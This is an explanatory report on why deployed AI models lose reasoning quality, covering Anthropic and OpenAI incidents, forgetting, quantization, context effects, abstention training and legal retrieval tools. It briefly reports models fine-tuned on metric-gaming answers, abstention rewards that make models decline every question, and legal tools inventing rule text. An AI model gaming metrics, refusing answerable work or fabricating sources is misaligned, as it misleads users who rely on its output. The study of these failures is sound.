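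Engineers settled the diagnosis with evidence more specific than a benchmark score. A Thai word in an English answer is visibly wrong without any statistics. For the compiler bug, they wrote a small program that returned correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. For the routing error, they could count the misrouted requests. The evidence was weaker for some models. They linked the compiler bug to Opus 3 through user reports that were consistent with it. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

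Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its early public explanations of the degraded output were incomplete. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a late August notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Opus 4.1 to a software rollout. Willison found the confirmation notable because complaints that a model has got worse often prove unfounded. On September 9, Anthropic described two bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and said that one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It published the full account on September 17, six weeks after the routing error began.

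### How dilution hides a large loss

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the overall score, even if it severely harms performance on those requests. Suppose misrouting lowered the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 50%. If *e* is the share of requests affected, the overall rate falls by 30*e* points. The table also shows the number of tasks needed to detect that fall, using the same 5% and 80% standards as before. The paired column again assumes that a tenth of the tasks change result.

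| Requests affected | Overall success | Fall | Tasks per version, separate samples | Tasks, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.76% | 0.24 points | 438,000 | 136,000 |
| 10% | 77.0% | 3.0 points | 2,900 | 870 |
| 16% | 75.2% | 4.8 points | 1,200 | 340 |

If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, a tester who sends 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of never reaching one. Tests run on separate machines that bypass the public routing system will never reach one, however many requests they send. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

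Recording which server handled each request helps far more than adding tasks. An engineer can then distinguish an 80% success rate from a 50% one with only about 36 requests from each group of servers. Outside customers usually can't group requests by server because the provider doesn't disclose which server handled them, but they can still compare results across days, platforms and user accounts.

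### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Claude Code's users complained again in the spring of 2026. This time Anthropic traced the problem to the harness, and the models and servers were working correctly.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic considered the loss acceptable for the added speed. A message in the product announced the change, but most users kept the default, and at least one wrote that they learned of it only after losing about a day's work. Users who had chosen a higher setting or had easier tasks would have noticed less. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 in response to customer complaints.

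On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's inactivity. The software was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued to edit files without the record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Users who never left a session idle for an hour did not encounter the bug.

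Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. They later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to have the reviewer examine.

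On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

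An evaluator using 500 paired tasks, a tenth of which change result, would detect a 3-point fall only a little more than half the time. A fall on one evaluation out of many could also be chance, but the matching drops on two models make that less likely. The ablation ties the loss to particular wording, which comparing scores before and after a release cannot do.

The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and the third came six days after Anthropic fixed the second. Each affected a different part of the traffic, so together they looked like an inconsistent decline across the whole product.

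### What users measured and how they judged the response

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that she concluded Claude had moved from researching code before changing it to editing first. According to the website Claw Times, which cites The Register, she found that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, and that an automatic check for behavior such as stopping too early went from no alerts before March 8 to about 10 a day.

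Laurenzo also reported that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a new display setting had removed the reasoning from locally stored transcripts without affecting the reasoning itself, which probably distorted her analysis. He added that the model had set its own reasoning length since February 9, and he defended the medium effort default as the best balance for most users. Anthropic reversed that default soon afterward.

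Cherny's objection to the figures for reasoning length is a good one, but it does not explain the fall in code reading, which is visible in the tool calls. Laurenzo was also not running a fixed test, so her tasks may have changed from month to month. The jump in alerts is informative only if the same check was running before March 8. Her audit is strong evidence that the tool behaved differently, but weaker evidence of how much capability it had lost.

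Other figures are harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Without knowing how TrustedSec weighted these measures, readers cannot compare its figure with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one change. Nolan also cites the testing company Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of tasks by Opus 4.7 and 51% by Opus 4.1. These nearly equal results come from different models, so they do not show that Claude Code deteriorated that spring.

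Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Some told the company they felt "gaslit" because it had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Others suspected it of rationing computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said the problems had specific technical causes. LeadDev argues that developers need information during an incident, not weeks later. Anthropic did announce the effort change, and Cherny answered Laurenzo publicly. But announcing a changed setting does little to help customers whose model is losing its reasoning because of a bug.

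InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who considered it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. Customers who don't know that the prompt changed have no reason to rerun their tests. InfoQ also describes a user who found the length limits still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's workaround for several faults improved the output. InfoQ considers this confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but only one user reported it and the workaround changed several things at once, so the result can't isolate the effect of the length limits.

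### Similar incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated its own programming assistant, Codex, after growing complaints in the autumn of 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large cause. It found several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.
- Performance fell each time the software replaced a long conversation with a summary to free up space in the context window.
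- A sampling bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

To find them, OpenAI moved all its staff to the version that customers used and removed more than 60 internal switches for turning features on and off. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. The team ruled out some suspected causes, such as two extra line breaks in the description of the model's tools, which made no difference to performance.

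The investigation missed at least one fault. John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, found that a security change released on October 1 had removed settings that specify where programs can find their software libraries. Programs started by Codex could then load the wrong library and run far more slowly. OpenAI had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onward and found equal performance. Those tests included version 0.43, which introduced the fault, but presumably ran on machines that did not depend on the missing settings. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with measurements of the slowdown and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

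Codex had trouble again after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人* (2026), OpenAI found that instructions written for earlier models activated too often or stopped Astra from checking its work. An optional context-management experiment, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, made the model stop early or answer old messages. OpenAI also removed several misconfigured serving engines that had measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled.

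## Why a model loses reasoning ability

Most of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI were caused by faults in the serving software or the harness, and the model's weights were sound. A model can also lose reasoning ability because further training or compression has changed its weights, or because something in its context interferes with the task. To check whether the context is the cause, the law firm can take a deadline question the assistant got wrong and ask it again in several new conversations, giving only the facts it needs. If the answers are now right, the cause was probably in the context. If they are still wrong, the firm should suspect the weights, the servers or the harness.

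### Further training that overwrites earlier skills

A network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so training on one task can make it worse at another. For example, a model might have a single weight, *w*, with an error of (*w* − 2)² on arithmetic and (*w* − 5)² on a new task. Training on arithmetic sets *w* to 2. Training only on the new task then moves *w* to 5, and the arithmetic error rises from 0 to 9. If half the examples in this second round of training are arithmetic, *w* settles at 3.5 and both errors are 2.25. A model with a separate weight for each task could do both perfectly.

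*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports both effects in real models. Mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting but cannot eliminate it, because a model's capacity is limited.

Graham and colleagues, who measured how often models contradict themselves, also tested arithmetic. They gave the 1,319 school problems in the GSM8K test to GPT-4.1 and to 13 versions of it that they had fine-tuned on narrow data:

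| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4.1) | 94% |
| Tasks answered by gaming a stated metric | 74% |
| The same, with reasoning added to the answers | 85% |
| Code with undisclosed security flaws | 78% |
| The same, with reasoning added to the answers | 93% |
| Nine other datasets | 93% to 95% |

Two models lost 20 and 16 points, far more than chance could explain with this many problems. Ten of the 13 models lost at most one point, so narrow training alone does not destroy a model's arithmetic ability.

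Adding reasoning to the training answers prevented nearly all of one loss and about half of the other. The original data may have taught the models to answer without working through the steps, in which case they kept much of the underlying skill, but Graham and colleagues did not test this. The two models that lost the most arithmetic ability also contradicted themselves most often on other questions, which suggests their errors vary from one attempt to the next.

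The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning for teaching a small Qwen model to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the existing network and caused more forgetting. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage from earlier fine-tuning, but not all of it once the model has overfitted.

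In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), fine-tuning all of Llama 2 7B on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on three tests of trivia and common sense. The surest way to reverse this kind of forgetting is to go back to the old weights. Developers can make this easy by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original ones unchanged. Removing the adapter then restores the original model exactly. The law firm rents its assistant, so it can go back only if the vendor still offers the March version.

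### Safety and preference training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the same weights that it uses for reasoning. Researchers call any resulting loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change in reasoning performance,

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

where *J*ᵣ is the score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the set of weights before safety training, and θ is the set after it. If Δᵣ is negative, the size of the drop is the tax.

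The same formula works for any stage of training. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 94.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 93.5% after training to favor preferred answers, and 95.2% after reinforcement learning. The middle stage had a Δᵣ of −1.0, and the finished model scored 0.7 points higher than the fine-tuned version. The one-point drop is only five problems and could be chance, but the example shows why a developer should measure each stage separately, because a gain in a later stage can hide a loss in an earlier one.

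*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies that found a trade-off between safety and reasoning in safety training. One found a better balance when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. Another group froze the weights most important for reasoning while it trained the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the trade-off depends on how developers train and test a model, and that they should measure the loss without assuming it is unavoidable.

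That caution is also justified for style. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on politically slanted economics answers, first in academic prose and then in the casual tone of an assistant. All four models scored 94% or 95% on GSM8K.

### Storing the weights with fewer digits

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization has to round the weights. For example, if the available values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4.

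*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that rounding is a particular risk for reasoning because small disturbances can build up over a long answer. Suppose rounding adds a 0.01% chance per token of an error that the model never corrects. A 100-token answer then has about a 1% chance of going wrong, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 63% chance. Real models correct some of their errors, so this calculation overstates the risk.

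At 4 bits, the measured losses are often small. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares five models at 32-bit and lower precision:

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B, 32-bit | 4-bit | Llama 3.1 8B, 32-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.4% | 69.8% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| StrategyQA | 64.2% | 62.6% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| LogiQA | 41.8% | 39.4% | 48.4% | 46.6% |
| ARC | 62.4% | 60.2% | 74.2% | 72.6% |

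All eight scores in the table fell, and the largest drop for any of the five models was 3.1 points. Every margin of error overlapped with the one for full precision, but that does not rule out a real loss, and a paired comparison of individual questions might well have confirmed one.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3 and Phi-4 models quantized to 3 and 4 bits. General-knowledge scores barely changed, but scores on reasoning tests fell more, especially at 3 bits. Even at 4 bits, the small Qwen3-4B lost more than four points on a mathematics competition. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations and found that the loss also depended heavily on the model's size, the rounding method and the type of task, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict the loss well.

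### Long inputs

Irrelevant text can make a model stop reasoning too early. Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. These are some of the results on GPQA, the graduate science test, and on a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
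|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 89.6% | 89.6% | 12,927 | 10,922 |

The models mentioned the passage from the plays only briefly in their reasoning, if at all, and did not confuse it with the problem. A closer study of Qwen3-32B found that the model mostly cut back on checking its answers. Its reasoning was 12% shorter than usual before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it.

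To confirm this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the irrelevant text, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the extra text must have caused the difference. Most of the loss from the missing checks was on medium and hard problems, with little on easy ones.

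Asking for more effort helped two models but not a third. On the olympiad problems after the Shakespeare passage, a prompt demanding maximum effort raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%, although the model wrote 14% more reasoning. Removing the passage afterward also had mixed results. When the researchers took Gemma's finished reasoning, deleted the Shakespeare and added an instruction to check everything again, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it reached on the problems alone. For Qwen, the same procedure recovered only 1.5 of the 6.7 points it had lost, less than the prompt had. Starting a new conversation is therefore safer than removing irrelevant text from an existing one.

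Length seems to matter much less when the task is only to find a fact. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When the filler was similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the river, its accuracy fell to 11–21%.

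The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the relevant statement has the score *s*\* and every other item has a score *s*ⱼ, the statement's share of attention is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose *e* raised to the power *s*\* is 100. A thousand neutral tokens that contribute 0.01 each add only 10 to the denominator, so the share is 100/110, or 0.91. If the context instead contains two conflicting statements that contribute 80 each, the share falls to 100/260, or 0.38. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors became common once the share fell below about 0.35.

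Liu tested only small models on this task and acknowledges that length may still harm reasoning. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs did harm two older models, reducing their accuracy far more than their ability to find the evidence. For the law firm, a file with three drafts that each give a different judgment date is probably more dangerous than a long file with one date.

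### Long conversations

People often give a model the facts of a task one message at a time. To measure how this affects performance, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and mentions the melting last.

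Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early, and keep relying on that answer after new facts contradicted it. For example, an assistant might calculate a deadline before the associate mentions a court holiday, then keep using the original date.

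Most of the loss was in reliability, and the models could often still do the task. *SeDT* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that performance in the best conversations fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst conversations grew by 112%.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured drops of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 22 for the older Qwen3-14B. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the successes to fail, raising overall success from 69% to 75%.

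Earlier replies are therefore part of the cause. Deleting all of them helped greatly when the task was to call software functions, but it made programming worse, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. Rerunning a conversation can change the answer by chance, but in a check on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited versions did much better than unedited reruns.

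*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the decline to misreading what the user wants, and recovers much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to match the answers they gave when they had all the facts at once, which brought them to 92% to 100% of their performance in that setting. Both results suggest that the ability was intact. A user who notices the problem can put all the facts into one message in a new conversation.

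A model's score can also fall during a conversation for other reasons. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The automatic judge did not receive evidence from earlier tool calls, so it may have marked correct later answers as unsupported.

### Repetitive loops

A reasoning model sometimes repeats the same passage until it reaches its output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. On competition mathematics at temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones.

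One cause is that restating a fact is easier to learn than finding the next step. Suppose the training examples restate a fact with probability *p* and otherwise take the correct next step. If the model cannot tell that step from *n* − 1 similar ones, training spreads the remaining probability evenly, and each gets

$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

If the probability of restating a fact is *p* = 0.3 and the rest is split evenly among *n* = 5 possible steps, each step has a probability of 0.14. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely option, so it restates the fact repeatedly. Each repetition also makes the next one more likely.

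At temperature 1 the model escapes loops more easily, but it still takes the correct step only 14% of the time. Similarly, Pipis and colleagues found that in real models a higher temperature removed most loops but left the small models' answers much longer than the larger model's. Raising the temperature reduces looping without fixing its cause, which requires better training.

An outside monitor that interrupts the model may also help. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that such a monitor cut repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops. This is weak evidence because each setup was run only three times.

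### False statements in the context

A fabrication can lead to what looks like a reasoning failure. Suppose the assistant invents a rule that the appeal period starts the day after the parties receive the judgment, then uses that rule to calculate a deadline. The arithmetic may be correct and the date still wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the date would record a reasoning error.

*PHRBENCH* (2026) measures this effect with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question comes with either accurate background material or a version containing one deliberate falsehood. The researchers tested 18 models and took ten answers to each prompt. The false material lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and the drop was generally larger for stronger models:

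| Model | Accurate material | False material | Drop in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |

A stronger model has more correct answers to lose. This explains the whole trend in the Qwen2.5 family but not the trend in Qwen3, where the larger model also lost a much greater share of its correct answers.

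Larger models also corrected the false statement more often. Qwen3-235B did so in 39% of its answers, compared with 26% for Qwen3-8B. But correcting the statement did not guarantee a correct result. Qwen3-235B both corrected it and answered correctly only 25% of the time. Misstated task conditions did the most damage, and outdated scientific theories did very little. A wrong date of judgment would therefore probably do more harm than an obsolete legal doctrine.

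The researchers wrote the falsehoods themselves, so the test shows what happens after a fabrication enters the context, but not how often that happens. GPT-5.2's answers also averaged only about 45 tokens, so a current model with room to reason might notice more of the falsehoods.

Reasoning can also lead to fabrication. *RecaLLM* (2026) reports that models copied facts from their context much less accurately after a stretch of reasoning, while their mathematics stayed as good as before. Even when given the exact words leading up to a value, the models often invented the value.

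### How the causes differ in practice

Few of these studies measured whether a model repeats the same wrong answer, so the second column of the table is partly inference.

| Cause | Errors on repeated attempts | Tasks affected | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Probably variable in the two damaged GPT-4.1 models | Often skills missing from the new training data | Restore the old weights; retraining may repair only part |
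| Safety or style training | Unneeded refusals are probably consistent; other errors are unclear | Depends on the training; many skills may be unaffected | Restore the old weights or retrain |
| Lower precision | Probably consistent, since the rounding is fixed | Mainly hard reasoning, and small models most | Use the full-precision weights |
| Long inputs | Probably variable, since the model skips some checks | Medium and hard problems; retrieval if statements conflict | Start again without the extra text |
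| Long conversations | Mostly variable | Larger for function calls and databases, small for summaries | Put all the facts in one new message |
| Loops | Consistent at temperature 0, variable above it | Mainly hard problems and small models | Raise the temperature, which helps only partly |
| False statements in the context | Probably consistent while the statement remains | Tasks that depend on the statement | Correct or remove it |

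The law firm can't inspect the model's weights, but it can test most of the entries in the last column. If long files caused the 12 wrong dates from April, using shorter files should bring the error rate back down.

### When the model never had the ability

None of these remedies will give the model an ability it never had. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested such a limit with short stories about where things are on a grid. A story might state that A is above B and B is to the left of C, then ask where A is relative to C. In one version, nonsense words replaced the words for directions. The prompt had no dictionary, but it included five examples in both nonsense and English, so the model could work out the meanings.

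| Steps needed | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 52% | 26% |

There are eight possible answers, so guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. Nonsense names for the objects made little difference.

GPT-4o's scores of 99% in English and 37% on the nonsense version come from different tasks, and the drop does not show that the model lost an ability it had in an earlier or better configuration. Nothing suggests that it ever handled the nonsense version reliably, so there is no earlier ability to restore.

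McPheat and colleagues interpret the results as a failure to combine what the model has learned. But much of the fall already appears in one-step questions, where there is nothing to combine, so the models seem mainly to have failed to learn the new words from the examples. o4-mini did learn something, since it stayed well above chance at every length in the table.

Both models are old, and the researchers tested nonsense directions only on these two. A model's limits also depend on the prompt. If the firm used private code words in its filing rules and the assistant had misapplied the rules from the first day, adding a glossary to the prompt might fix the problem.

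## Choosing a remedy that fits the error

The same wrong deadline might call for a clearer prompt, a corrected holiday list, an older version of the assistant or a date calculator. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, recommend retrieval for errors of knowledge and step-by-step reasoning methods for errors of logic. That is a sensible start, but it leaves out errors that began with an update, where the best remedy is usually to undo something. The procedure below checks for that before trying to improve the model:

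1. Check the answer against an outside record, such as a court database or a calendar.
2. If it is wrong, ask again in a new conversation, giving only the facts the task needs. If the answer is now right, correct or shorten the context.
3. If it is still wrong, run saved tasks of the same kind on the earlier version or settings. If those do clearly better, find the change and undo it.
4. If they do no better, reword the question and allow the model to say "I don't know". If it is sometimes right, try a better prompt or more reasoning. If it expresses doubt, let it abstain. If it is confidently wrong every time, supply the missing fact through retrieval, or a tool that does the calculation.
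5. Rerun the tasks with the remedy in place, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Rewording comes before retrieval in step 4 because it takes little effort, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it rarely helps with persistent errors. A majority vote is worth trying only on tasks the model usually gets right.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can reward abstention during reinforcement learning. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" *c* points, where *c* is between 0 and 1. The model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above *c*. (Subtracting *c* from each reward and dividing by 1 − *c* gives the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.)

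*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward often fails in practice. Early in training, a model that solves few problems earns more by declining all of them, so it may never learn to solve them. In one experiment, a small network could either solve a maze or take an easy path to a safe square. When the safe square earned 0.3 points or more, a network trained with a standard method soon went there every time. At 0.1 points, the network almost stopped going there.

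The mathematics shows why a model gets stuck. Let *p*_S, *p*_A and *p*_E be the probabilities of success, abstention and error. Standard training maximizes the average reward, *p*_S + *c p*_A. If the model chooses among the three outcomes by the formula for token probabilities at temperature 1, raising the score for success changes the average reward at the rate

$$p_S\,(1 - p_S - c\,p_A)$$

Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and errs 1%. The rate is 0.01 × 0.598, or about 0.006, so training barely changes the model. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

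$$(1-c)\ln p_S + c\,\ln(1-p_E)$$

For the same model, the corresponding rate is about 0.594, roughly 100 times as high, because the logarithm gives much more weight to a rare success.

They used this method to train small Qwen3 models on mathematics, with a line in each prompt stating how cautious to be. On AIME, a high school competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of questions, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the comparison model never abstained, it got 20.9% right, so the cautious model got 17.8% right, declined about 73%, and was right on two-thirds of the questions it answered.

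Other trials also reduced errors, but usually with greater drawbacks. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model declined to answer 41% of the questions, which leaves about 49% right, compared with at most 67.5% before. The same reward made a small Granite model decline every question. On open-ended questions, the training did not reduce hallucination, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

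*KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention early in training, while a fixed reward scale of 1, 0 and −1 made abstention rise quickly as accuracy fell. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports better results with a reward based on retrieved documents. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on another, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier value.

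These models are all small, so the effects may be stronger or weaker in leading ones. Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and better reasoners were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

### Allowing a finished model to abstain

A law firm can't retrain an AI assistant it rents, but it can let the assistant abstain. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how well this works on questions about case law. Each of the 5,314 questions contained an excerpt from a US judgment that cites a case, and the model had to pick the cited case's holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

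| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |

The last two are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. So a user can choose how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains.

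Most of these models chose a wrong authority even though they were allowed to abstain. However, the three that write text ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models at higher settings might do better. Ordinary research may be harder than this test, though, because a request for a supporting case does not list "none" as an option.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval can supply a missing fact and can also help a model recognize that a fact is missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions that its document collection could answer and 300 about features added after the collection ended. A single retrieval of five passages made models admit ignorance significantly more often in 38 of 40 configurations.

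Allowing up to two further rounds of searching undid some of this benefit. It reduced correct abstentions in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Some answers denied that the new feature existed. One from Qwen3 32B, for example, said that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game", although the game now has it. A legal assistant with an outdated index could make the same mistake about a recent judgment.

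*Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, is the best-known test of retrieval in law. The researchers tested three commercial research tools, all with retrieval, on 202 preregistered questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 containing a false premise. They ran Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from May 23 to 27.

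They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined or gave no source for its main claims. Because one hallucination can have several causes, the last two columns can overlap:

| Tool | Hallucinated | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning |
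|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 65% | 18% | 47% | 28% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 20% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 42% | 25% | 20% | 61% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21%, Westlaw's tool in 44% and Ask Practical Law AI in about 46%.

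The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misread them. It reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it made up a paragraph about deadlines and attributed it to the federal bankruptcy rules. Better search would help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, whose main problem was reasoning about the documents it had found.

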